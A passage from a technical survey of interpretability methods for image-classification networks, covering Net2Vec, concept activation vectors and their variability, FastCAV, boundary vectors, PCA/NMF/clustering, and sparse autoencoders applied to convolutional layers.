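Some of the gain in segmentation probably comes from the thresholds. A unit's mask covers only 0.5% of positions on average, which limits its IoU for large concepts. A combination can cover every position where any of several units is active, so it would do better on a large concept even if each unit responded only to that concept. The classification task uses no thresholds, so its results are cleaner evidence that information about a concept is spread over several units.

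To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest absolute weights and retrained the detector on those. In conv5, segmentation performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Scene classification came close to its best accuracy with about 15 units, and accuracy for most categories levelled off by 50. A different way of choosing the units might need fewer.

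Combining units improved results by a factor of 5–6 for networks trained without human labels, compared with 2–4 for networks trained with them. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more units.

The single unit outperformed the combination mostly on concepts with few training examples. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at classification in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. Training 256 weights on 20 positive examples can easily overfit. In segmentation, the combination also did poorly on objects that cover less than 1% of the image, which is less than two cells of a 13 × 13 grid. These failures are therefore only weak evidence that the network stores those concepts in single units.

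#### Units that serve several concepts

Some units were the best for many concepts, which would be rare if each concept had its own unit. In conv1, about 15% of the units were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, where an even split would give each unit 10.7. About the same share were best for at least 30 concepts in classification, where an even split would give each unit 18.6. In the later layers, many units were not the best for any concept.

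The unit that outlines a concept best can still outline it badly. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* lists 25 concepts for which unit 19 of conv1 gave the best outlines. Its IoU was 0.25 for "aquarium" but 0.0000 for "wave", so for some of these concepts no unit worked well.

The better evidence for sharing comes from 13 conv5 units that each had an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts on both training and validation images. Unit 66 scored about 0.2 for each of "horse", "sheep" and "cow", and seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. Unit 248 scored well on bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley, apparently because it responds to circular, swirly patterns. These units aren't necessarily polysemantic, because each may detect a single thing that Broden doesn't label.

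#### Images that don't activate the best unit

Fong and Vedaldi also computed the IoU for each image separately. The best single unit had an IoU of zero on many images containing the concept, often because none of its activations exceeded the threshold. The pooled IoU hides these misses because large overlaps in other images can make up for them.

They then sorted the images with a non-zero score and looked at one from each tenth of the range. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination gave informative masks for most of these images, even in the lowest tenth. The single units' masks made sense only in the higher tenths.

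Unit 96, the "train" unit, is an even clearer case. It gave the best outlines of trains, but the first picture of a train ranked only 27th among the images that activated it most. This can happen because the IoU used to choose the unit was computed only on pictures with trains. For the weighted combination of units, most of the top images showed trains or things that looked like them, including buses and a washing machine.

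#### Weights as a description of the concept

In conv5, the units with larger positive weights in a concept's combination also tended to have a higher IoU for that concept on their own. This correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the concepts.

The weight vectors also show which concepts the layer represents similarly, but the results depend on the task. With the segmentation weights, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (a cosine of 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). With the classification weights, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). A picture of a dog usually contains a muzzle, so weights that detect muzzles are useful for finding dog pictures, but they would be much less useful for outlining the whole dog. Training on whole-image labels therefore does not push the weights to separate a concept from whatever appears with it.

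### Training a concept activation vector

The same problem applies to CAVs, which also learn from whole images. Kim and colleagues designed them so that a user can test any concept by collecting pictures of it. In one of their tests, 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough. The steps are:

1. Collect a set of concept images and a set of random images without the concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record a layer's activations, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one vector z per image.
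3. Train a linear classifier, which learns weights v and a bias b such that v · z + b is positive for concept images and negative for the others.
4. Take v as the CAV, usually after scaling it to length 1.

The boundary between the two sets consists of the points where v · z + b = 0. For any two points on it, z₁ and z₂, subtracting one equation from the other gives v · (z₁ − z₂) = 0. The CAV, v, is therefore normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points in the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest.

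Researchers usually train the classifier with logistic regression, which minimises the cross entropy, or with a support vector machine (SVM). When a boundary can separate the two sets completely, a linear SVM finds the one that leaves the widest gap between them.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to fur and one that responds to grass. Two photographs of dogs give the vectors (4, 2) and (4, 4), and two other photographs give (0, 0) and (0, 2). The widest gap lies between (4, 2) and (0, 2), so the SVM's CAV is (1, 0) and the boundary is at a fur value of 2. The dog photographs contain more grass on average, but the CAV gives grass no weight because fur alone separates the two sets.

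#### Relative CAVs

A relative CAV is trained against images of a second concept instead of random images. Kim and colleagues introduced it because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular, so ordinary CAVs don't separate them well. To compare three textures, they trained the CAV for stripes against a mixture of dotted and meshed images, and trained the other two CAVs in the same way.

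Training a CAV to separate similar concepts makes it more specific, but removes what the concepts share. For example, a CAV for dogs against cats is unlikely to include fur, because both animals have it. It can tell a dog from a cat, but its output for a picture of a car may be meaningless because the training examples included nothing like a car.

#### Checking what a CAV has captured

Kim and colleagues did the sorting by cosine similarity described earlier on pictures they hadn't used to train the CAV. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Like the pinstripes that came top for "CEO", this result makes sense, but it shows an association with the example images and doesn't isolate the concept. Kim and colleagues suggest using such sorting to reveal biases in the examples.

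They also optimised images to match a CAV, starting from a random image. The CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that resembled those things. This is some evidence that a CAV detects its concept, but weaker evidence that it detects nothing else, since an image can contain a recognisable corgi and still get much of its score from the grass around it.

### How a CAV differs from a dissected unit

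Network Dissection starts with a unit and searches for a concept that matches it, leaving the unit unnamed if no concept passes the cut-off. CAV training starts with a concept and always returns a direction. Kim and colleagues point out that even randomly chosen images, used in place of examples of the concept, produce a CAV.

In a space with at least 99 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 100 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. A flattened late layer of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations per image. So when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained CAVs on 50 positive and 50 negative images for each of 148 concepts, every concept was perfectly separable on the training images. The same would almost certainly have happened with 148 random ways of dividing the images, so only accuracy on new images can show whether a CAV has learned its concept.

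The two methods therefore need different checks. A dissected unit certainly exists in the network, since later layers receive its activation, but its name may be wrong. With a CAV, the name is chosen before training, and the risk is that the direction reflects accidents of the examples. Kim and colleagues checked for this by repeating the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and rejecting a CAV if the scores derived from it weren't consistent.

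### How the other images change the CAV

A CAV depends as much on the images without the concept as on the images with it. In the fur and grass example, suppose the dog pictures stay the same but the two other photographs show living rooms, with vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0). The widest gap is now between (4, 2) and (1, 0), so the CAV points along (3, 2) and gives grass two thirds of the weight of fur. The boundary is where 3 × fur + 2 × grass = 9.5. An empty lawn with the vector (0, 6) scores 12, so this CAV classifies it as a dog, although the first CAV would have rejected it. Both CAVs classify all their training images correctly.

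Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse this dependence by treating the CAV as a random vector, whose value depends on which images the researcher happens to draw. The analysis is simplest for the PatternCAV, which is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. If the concept images come from a distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and the other images from one with mean μ_o and covariance Σ_o, then

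expected CAV = μ_c − μ_o

covariance of the CAV = Σ_c/n_c + Σ_o/n_o

where n_c and n_o are the numbers of images. The covariance measures how much the CAV varies from one draw to the next, and it shrinks as the sets grow. The expected CAV contains μ_o however many images there are. With 10,000 living rooms as the other images, a researcher would get a very stable estimate of how dogs differ from living rooms. Repeating the training with new draws from the same pool can't reveal that the pool itself was a poor choice.

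Variation between draws can also persist with large example sets. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studied scores in language models from a related method with curved boundaries, and fitted their variance with a/N + b, where N is the number of examples. In one layer, a was 0.235 and b was 0.0368. With those values, b would make up about 94% of the fitted variance at 100 examples, and adding more examples doesn't reduce b.

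Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, measured how much ordinary CAVs vary in image networks. For each Broden concept, they used the same 60 images and trained SVMs against 30 different sets of 60 random ImageNet images. Two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.338 in an Inception-v3 (an angle of about 70 degrees) and 0.400 in a ResNet-50. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the SVM training, but it's still far more than one would expect from the usual phrase "the CAV for stripes". Yet the CAVs had an average accuracy of 93% in the Inception-v3 and 87% in the ResNet-50.

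Schnoor and colleagues also looked for the worst case. They chose whether each of several classes should have mostly positive or mostly negative scores, then searched for a CAV that produced those signs. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, different choices for three classes led to different scores for how the concept affected each class. The search works directly on vectors in the layer, so it shows that a manipulated CAV can change the explanation, but not that someone could find a set of ordinary photographs that would produce that CAV.

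### Whether accuracy identifies the concept

Researchers often judge a CAV's quality by its accuracy on new images. Low accuracy means either that the layer doesn't contain the concept in a form a linear classifier can read, or that there were too few examples to find it.

High accuracy is harder to interpret. Schnoor and colleagues show that, if each set's projections are normally distributed, the best achievable accuracy depends only on the means and variances of the two distributions and how common each set is. Two quite different directions can share those values, so we can't use accuracy alone to determine which one belongs to the concept.

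Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this by building CAVs that were deliberately wrong. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary CAV on images with and without horses.
2. Apply it to further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second CAV with those 50 images as the positive set and the original images without horses as the negative set.
4. Test both CAVs on the same new images, half of which contain horses.

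The second CAV's training images contained no horses. Across the 148 concepts, these false-positive CAVs reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Since guessing gives 50%, the false-positive CAVs achieved about three quarters of the ordinary CAVs' improvement over guessing.

Backgrounds may not explain all of that success. The false positives for "horse" might include cows, whose legs and torsos look like a horse's, as well as empty pastures. The labellers may also have missed a few horses. Even so, a direction learned from pictures without the labelled concept can classify the concept well, so we can't conclude from an accuracy of around 80% that a CAV represents the concept.

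The two kinds of CAV also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, while the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, had a cosine of 0.44. The 0.62 is somewhat inflated, because the first CAV was used to select the positive images for the second, and both used the same negative images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary CAVs get much of their accuracy from features that merely accompany the concept.

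Subtracting the wrong CAV's contribution from the ordinary one offers a partial remedy:

v_new = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp

where v and v_fp both have length 1. For "car", an image optimised for the ordinary CAV showed vegetation and stretches of road, and these were much fainter in the image for v_new. This method would also remove legitimate features that the false positives share with the concept, such as the legs in the horse example.

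### Measures that go beyond accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three further measures. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they have replaced with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the detector's output that falls inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the projection changes when they alter an image in a way that should leave the concept intact, such as flipping it:

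R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / |Δz|

where Δz is the change in the activations and v has length 1.

The table gives three of the results for CAVs with one weight per channel, each trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images.

| How the CAV was obtained | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages (PatternCAV) | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
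| Matching outlines | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Average of classifier and outline CAVs | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

The outline CAVs resemble Net2Vec's segmentation weights, but they use the strength of each activation, not just whether it exceeds a threshold. They have the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy. For "car", these CAVs seemed to respond to shiny metal, whereas the classifier CAVs responded to wheels and road. Averaging the two types does not reduce ordinary accuracy and improves the other two scores, but it requires outlines.

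Hard accuracy is the most informative of the three measures. The drop in accuracy is unlikely to be due only to the unusual images created by pasting objects onto random backgrounds. Such images could lower any detector's accuracy, but the outline CAVs lost only 12 percentage points while the classifier CAVs lost 28. Even the best result is close to guessing, so none of these methods reliably found the object once its usual background was gone.

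The segmentation score needs a baseline. If an object covers 15% of an image, a detector that spreads its output evenly over the image scores 0.15. A score of 0.186 therefore shows a preference for the object only if the objects typically cover less than 18.6% of the image.

Robustness can be even more misleading. In a flattened layer with 100,352 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change in the activations, so its average robustness would be about 0.997. That is higher than the 0.938 that the flattened classifier CAVs scored when the background changed, even though a random direction detects nothing. Robustness is therefore informative only for a detector that is also accurate.

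As the training sets grew from 10 to 250 images, the classifier and outline CAVs became steadily more accurate, but the PatternCAVs did not. If 99 of 100 dog pictures contain grass, the one without it barely changes an average, whereas a classifier can move its boundary in response.

### Faster estimates with FastCAV

The cost of training an SVM for every concept, layer and set of random images adds up. Schmalwasser and colleagues replace it with an average. Their FastCAV points from the mean of all the images, μ, towards the mean of the concept images:

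v ∝ (1/n_c) Σ_x (z(x) − μ), summed over the concept images

b = −v · μ

In the first fur and grass example, the dog pictures average (4, 3) and all four pictures average (2, 2), so the FastCAV points along (2, 1). Unlike the SVM's direction, it has a grass component, because the dog pictures contain more grass on average.

Schnoor and colleagues show that with equal numbers of images in the two sets, this vector is exactly half the PatternCAV, so the two have the same direction and accuracy. Ridge regression, another common linear method, gives nearly the same direction when its penalty on large weights is strong enough.

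Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_o), where Σ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of channels that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. The result is the same direction as FastCAV's if all channels vary equally and independently, but real channels generally don't. FastCAV was still more accurate than the full discriminant in several networks, probably because 120 images are far too few to estimate a covariance in hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

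FastCAV was on average 46.4 times, and up to 63.6 times, as fast as the SVM. It was slightly more accurate in most of the networks tested, for example 89% against 87% in the ResNet-50, but less accurate in ConvNeXt, a large network (90% against 93%). This speed allowed Schmalwasser and colleagues to train CAVs for textures after every pass through the data during the training of a ResNet-50. The CAVs became more accurate as the network did, with sharp rises when the learning rate dropped.

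FastCAVs were also more stable. With the same resampled random images, they had an average cosine of 0.795 in Inception-v3, compared with 0.338 for SVM-based CAVs. This is partly because the mean of the concept images is the same every time. The added stability doesn't bring the direction closer to the concept. The PatternCAV, which has the same direction as the FastCAV when the sets are equal in size, had the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation score in the comparison above.

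### Concept boundary vectors

Averages use every image equally. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, takes the opposite approach and uses only the activations nearest to the border between two concepts. An algorithm finds pairs of close neighbours, with a₊ from one concept and a₋ from the other, and computes a vector of length 1 across each gap:

n = (a₊ − a₋) / |a₊ − a₋|

The concept boundary vector is the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to all of these. If it must have length 1, it is their average rescaled to that length. In the first fur and grass example, the only pair is (4, 2) and (0, 2), so the boundary vector is (1, 0), the same as the SVM's.

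Walker argues for this method on the grounds that the classification loss often stays low when a CAV rotates away from its best position, while the cosine objective worsens more quickly. The cosine objective therefore constrains the direction more tightly, which matters because many directions can classify a concept well.

Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept and using a 64-dimensional layer near the output. In almost every case, adding a boundary vector to the activations raised the output for the target digit more than adding a CAV did. Turning a 0 into a 2 in the network's output also took a smaller change along the boundary vector than along the CAV. Walker also tested whether the vector between digits 1 and 2 plus the vector between digits 2 and 3 resembled the vector between 1 and 3, and likewise for other digits.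 It did so more often with boundary vectors. The paper presents these gains mostly as graphs, so their average size is hard to state.

The test is easy, because the network was trained to separate exactly these concepts and the vectors are all relative. Stripes or grass in a network trained on photographs would be harder. The search for pairs also takes time proportional to the square of the number of images. In a vision transformer, it found fewer pairs in the later layers, which increases the risk of overfitting. Mislabelled images could be especially harmful, because their activations lie among those of the other concept and can easily form close pairs with them.

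## Finding directions without labels

A CAV can only detect a concept that somebody thought to collect pictures of. Researchers can avoid that limit by recording activation vectors from many unlabeled images, searching for a set of directions that describes the vectors well, and naming the directions afterwards, either from the images that activate them most or by IoU as in Network Dissection. The common methods differ in how they judge that description, so they can find quite different directions in the same layer.

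### What each method optimises

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for fur and one for sky, and the activation vectors at four positions are (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 2). Each position shows either fur or sky and activates the matching channel strongly or weakly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which the activations vary most. If μ is the mean of the N activation vectors, the first component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

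(1/N) Σ_n (v · (x_n − μ))²

Each later component maximises the same quantity while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. The score of a new position is v · (x − μ). In the example, the first component is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 5, and the second is (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 0.5. The first contrasts fur with sky and the second measures their total, so neither component detects fur alone or sky alone. A new position that contains plenty of both, (3, 3), scores 0 on the first component, the same as a position that contains neither. Doumanoglou and colleagues add that PCA misses concepts that contribute little to the variance.

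Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) describes each activation vector as a sum of parts d_k in amounts h_nk, where neither the parts nor the amounts can be negative. It minimises

Σ_n |x_n − Σ_k h_nk d_k|²

With two parts, NMF gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the example, and the new position (3, 3) contains 3 of each. To score a new position, a program keeps the parts fixed and finds the amounts of each that fit it best. There is no simple direction to project onto, because the amount of one part depends on which other parts are available. NMF also requires non-negative activations, so it works after a ReLU but not on networks such as EfficientNet, whose activation function can output negative values.

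The k-means method places K centres m_k among the activation vectors so as to minimise

Σ_n min_k |x_n − m_k|²

and assigns each new position to the nearest centre. In the example, the two centres are (3, 0) and (0, 3). The position (3, 3) is equally far from both, and k-means has to pick one although the position contains both things. With two centres, the rule is a linear detector, since x is closer to m₁ whenever (m₁ − m₂) · x exceeds (|m₁|² − |m₂|²)/2. Its direction is a contrast, like that of a relative CAV. (Klindt and colleagues compared directions from k-means with single units.)

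A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reproduce activation vectors from a few active features. It usually has more features than the layer has units. Feature i has the activation f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i), which is also its score for a new position, and training minimises

Σ_n [ |x_n − b − Σ_i f_i(x_n) d_i|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x_n) |d_i| ]

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. The decoding direction w_i and the encoding direction d_i can differ.

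Because of the penalty, an SAE can find more features than there are units. In the earlier example of superposition, A lay along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C halfway between them. If C appears alone at strength 1, the SAE can rebuild the vector (0.71, 0.71) perfectly either from A and B, with a total activation of 1.41, or from C alone, with an activation of 1. The penalty is lower for C, so the SAE learns to use C. It makes an error when A and B do appear together at strength 1, because C at 1.41 gives the same vector with a lower total activation than A and B, which add up to 2. An SAE, like superposition, therefore relies on features rarely appearing together.

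### Splitting a unit by its strongest images

These methods describe a whole layer. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from one unit and ask which directions lie behind its response. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Average each channel over the grid for every image in a dataset, choose a unit, and take the 100 images with the highest averages for that unit.
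2. Compute the distances between the averaged activation vectors of these images. Merge the closest images into groups, then merge the closest groups, and stop when the next merge would exceed a chosen distance.
3. Run k-means with the number of groups from step 2. Discard images far from their centre, and groups with fewer than five images.
4. Average the vectors in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1. This is the concept vector.

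The distance in step 2 uses all the channels, so images that activate the chosen unit equally can still end up in different groups.

O'Mahony and colleagues tried this on a late layer of Inception-v3 with 2,048 channels, using 130 images from each ImageNet class. Unit 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes. With a distance threshold of 15, its images formed three groups, but the third contained only three pictures of net-like patterns and was discarded. Removing outliers left 52 of the 100 images. An image optimised for the unit itself was hard to interpret. Of the images optimised for the two concept vectors, one showed round shapes with the dimple of an apple's stem, and the other showed large green areas like playing fields. Unit 5 responded to both peacocks and vans, and unit 27 to both toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Most of the units they analysed in this layer were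 polysemantic to some degree.

The threshold determines how finely the method divides concepts. For unit 1, which responds to underwater scenes, thresholds from about 14 to 17 yield one vector for scenes such as coral and another for scuba divers, while thresholds above 17 yield a single vector. The method has no criterion for which division is right, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

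Eight people, three of them experts, judged concepts from the first eight units. Asked to spot the image that belonged to a different concept vector, they were always correct. They also agreed with the proposed label for a set of images 97% of the time, and the only disagreement came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". This shows that the groups look coherent, but telling apples from football pitches is easy, and each person answered only four such questions.

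O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images in a group project much further onto their concept vector than onto the unit. This is true by construction, because the scaled average of a group has the highest average projection for its images of any vector of length 1.

Another drawback of averaging is that it keeps whatever the groups share. Suppose the unit's activation is 5 for both apples and sports, and each group also has its own channel with an activation of 3. The concept vectors are (5, 3, 0)/5.83 and (5, 0, 3)/5.83, and their cosine is 0.74. A typical apple image then projects 5.83 onto the apple vector and 4.29 onto the sports vector. The real vectors differ in many other channels, so they may overlap less, but a user would still need to choose a threshold carefully. Subtracting the mean of the two groups would remove the shared part.

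### Splitting a channel inside the network

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace a polysemantic unit with separate channels by sorting its incoming weights, whereas a concept vector leaves the unit in place. Their method needs class labels, but nobody has to name the concepts or outline them in the images, so it is partly label-free.

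The first step is to find units that are relevant to more than one class. A unit's relevance to a class score is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, summed over the grid. A unit counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total relevance in at least 75% of the class's training images.

A unit that is relevant to two breeds of dog may simply detect dogs. To distinguish such units from polysemantic ones, which respond to different features in each class, Hesse and colleagues compute how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the unit, averaged over the images of each class. They call the unit polysemantic if the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5. They chose 0.5 because almost all class pairs below it also had unrelated names in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

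The split sorts the unit's incoming weights into those that matter mainly for the first class (w₁), those that matter mainly for the second (w₂) and the rest (w_r). The first new channel has the weights w₁ + w_r, and the second has w₂ + w_r. Since the remaining weights now appear twice, a third channel with only w_r enters with a negative sign:

(w₁ + w_r) + (w₂ + w_r) − w_r = w₁ + w₂ + w_r

The new channels' weights sum to the original unit's weights, so the network's output stays the same as long as the channels are added before the ReLU. Each new channel could have been a unit in the layer, but it need not be a combination of the layer's existing units. O'Mahony and colleagues, by contrast, only combine existing units.

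Hesse and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Unit 1660 is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and the cosine similarity between its two lists of contributions is 0.47. After the split, one channel closely followed the original unit on new images of clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers. The other channel did the reverse. The table shows average activations on validation images for all the polysemantic units they found, as a percentage of the original unit's activation.

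| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

These figures show a clean separation between the two classes, but the test used only images from those classes, and only those images in which the original unit was relevant. Each new channel may therefore still detect more than one thing across ImageNet. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the image optimised for the clock channel. The method handles two classes at a time. Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in late layers, where class labels are a better guide to what a unit detects.

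### Learning detectors by clustering

A method can sort a whole layer's activations into concepts without class labels or a starting unit. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) starts from the observation that an image patch usually contains only a few of the many things a network might detect. For example, a patch of a red car matches "car" and "red", but not "plane", "sky" or "white". Good detectors should therefore rarely accept the same patch.

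Their method learns a set of detectors with the output

y_p,i = σ((w_i · x_p − b_i)/M_i)

for detector i at position p. The directions w_i have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the whole set is a rotation of the natural basis. Training combines four losses:

- The sparsity loss is the entropy −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i, where q_i is detector i's share of the total output at a position. It is low when one detector dominates.
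- The maximum activation loss, −Σ_i q_i log₂ y_i, is low only if the dominant detector also has an output near 1.
- The inactive classifier loss penalises detectors that accept too few positions.
- The maximum margin loss, 1/M, favours a gradual sigmoid.

The sparsity loss alone would not be enough. Two detectors with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47, and so do two with outputs of 0.09 and 0.01, although neither detector in the second pair accepts the position. The maximum activation loss is 0.47 for the first pair and 3.79 for the second.

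The margin loss works together with these two. A projection that exceeds the threshold by 1 gives an output of σ(4) = 0.98 when M = 0.25, but only σ(1) = 0.73 when M = 1. With a larger M, activation vectors must therefore lie further from the boundary before the detector's output is close to 0 or 1. The margin loss and the maximum activation loss together favour boundaries that pass through sparsely populated regions.

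In both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, adding the inactive classifier loss took the detectors from worse than single units to better than them at matching Broden's concepts overall. With 512 detectors and one of the settings tested, the loss penalises any detector that accepts less than about 0.14% of positions.

#### Whether the directions should be at right angles

Doumanoglou and colleagues argued in 2023 that independent concepts, such as "car" and "red", need perpendicular directions, since otherwise a car would count as slightly red. In support, they reported that the angles between 660 directions learned from labels in a 512-channel ResNet-18 layer averaged 85.7 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.8. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 512 dimensions would average 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Pairs far from perpendicular are more informative, and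 the closest pair was only 45.5 degrees apart.

In 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues dropped the restriction. This raised the detectors' average precision in the ResNet-18 (the share of the positions a detector accepts that carry its label) from 0.71 to 0.88, but the detectors covered fewer concepts. Two new losses made up for the lost coverage. One gives more weight to positions that many detectors accept, and the other penalises detectors that accept too many positions.

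A further loss shifts an image's activation vectors to the nearest point where every detector outputs exactly ½, then passes them through the rest of the network. It favours directions that make the resulting class prediction as uncertain as possible. The reasoning is that the prediction should be uncertain when all the concepts the network relies on are ambiguous.

#### Comparison with PCA and NMF

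Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the methods on the last convolutional layer of five networks. They learned the directions from Broden-based images without using the labels, then named and scored them with Network Dissection. Besides precision, they report a measure labelled variety in the table, which is the area under a curve showing the number of distinct concepts detected at each IoU cut-off. A concept whose best detector has an IoU of 0.3 counts at every cut-off up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the area. Variety is therefore the sum of the best IoUs for all the named concepts.

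The table shows the results when the number of directions was seven eighths of the number of channels.

| Network | Precision: PCA | NMF | Clustering | Variety: PCA | NMF | Clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 5.6 | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.28 | – | 0.76 | 2.7 | – | 16.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
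| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 34.2 |

PCA generally did badly, as one would expect if its directions tend to be contrasts and totals. In the ResNet-18, its directions matched only 65 distinct concepts, compared with 194 for NMF and 222 for clustering, and most of its matches were textures. Its one success was in EfficientNet, where its IoUs had a higher sum than those of clustering (42.3 to 31.4) when multiple detectors for the same concept were all counted.

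Clustering clearly outperformed NMF in three of the four networks where NMF applies, and the two were about level in VGG-16. Clustering's recall, the share of a concept's positions that the detector accepts, was also slightly higher than NMF's, so the gain in precision didn't come from accepting only the easiest patches.

Recall was low for every method, though. In the ResNet-18, detectors trained on labels had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.60, while those from one variant of clustering had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.20. Several clustering detectors often shared a label. When Doumanoglou and colleagues merged these, recall rose to 0.35 and precision fell to 0.73, so the detectors for one concept were partly picking out different examples of it. The sparsity loss, which rises when two detectors accept the same position, may encourage this.

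They also built artificial data in which the directions of three concepts weren't perpendicular and had some negative components. The method recovered all three with an IoU of 1. PCA, NMF and k-means can't represent these directions properly, because PCA requires perpendicular directions, and NMF's parts and the k-means centres have positive values. The data followed the model that the clustering method assumes, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

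### The missing curve detectors

None of these comparisons used more directions than channels, so they don't show what an SAE could find. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of that network. The curve detectors made a good test because earlier work had measured their responses thoroughly and found gaps in the orientations they covered.

Gorton sampled activation vectors from 10 positions in each ImageNet training image and trained each SAE on 5 billion vectors, counting repeats. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, give small activations, so she sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. The SAE for the first layer had twice as many features as inputs, those for the next two layers had four times as many, and those for mixed3a and mixed3b had eight times as many. In mixed3a and mixed3b, she used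 only one branch, a group of channels with the same kernel size. For mixed3b this was the 5 × 5 branch, which contains most of the curve detectors.

She then repeated the earlier tuning experiment with drawn curves, this time recording the activations of the SAE's features. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves in several of the orientations where the network had no curve unit. The paper shows tuning curves for some of these new features, but it doesn't give their total number or how much of the range they cover.

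This result suggests that the network represents curves in the missing orientations but spreads them over several units. It would also explain why other units had partly filled the gaps in the earlier experiment. The evidence is fairly direct because the drawn curves were not used to train the SAE. However, Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents its features as examples, without a systematic count of how many are interpretable.

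In some of the other examples, the SAE split polysemantic units into separate features. Attempts to classify unit 44 in conv2d1 had failed, and the SAE divided it into features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and more complex patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE found one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

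Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it less cleanly, mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with larger values of the penalty weight λ. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, since a heavier penalty should favour one feature per curve if the two curves seldom appear together. But it also shows that the double-curve feature depended on the choice of λ.

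### Sparse features in later convolutional networks

More recent work on other networks has had similarly mixed results. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft. Sharma also blurred patches of the images and suppressed selected features to see how the class scores changed, and concluded that the features were partially interpretable and relevant to the classes. Some features were still polysemantic. The features also located things only coarsely, because a late layer has a coarse grid and an SAE that works on one position at a time can't make it finer.

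*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) makes a convolutional network's own features sparse instead of using a separate SAE. The paper argues that an SAE has only two layers, which limits how well it can turn dense activations into a few sparse ones. The method requires training a new network, so it can't explain one that already exists.

### The number of directions, the starting point and the data

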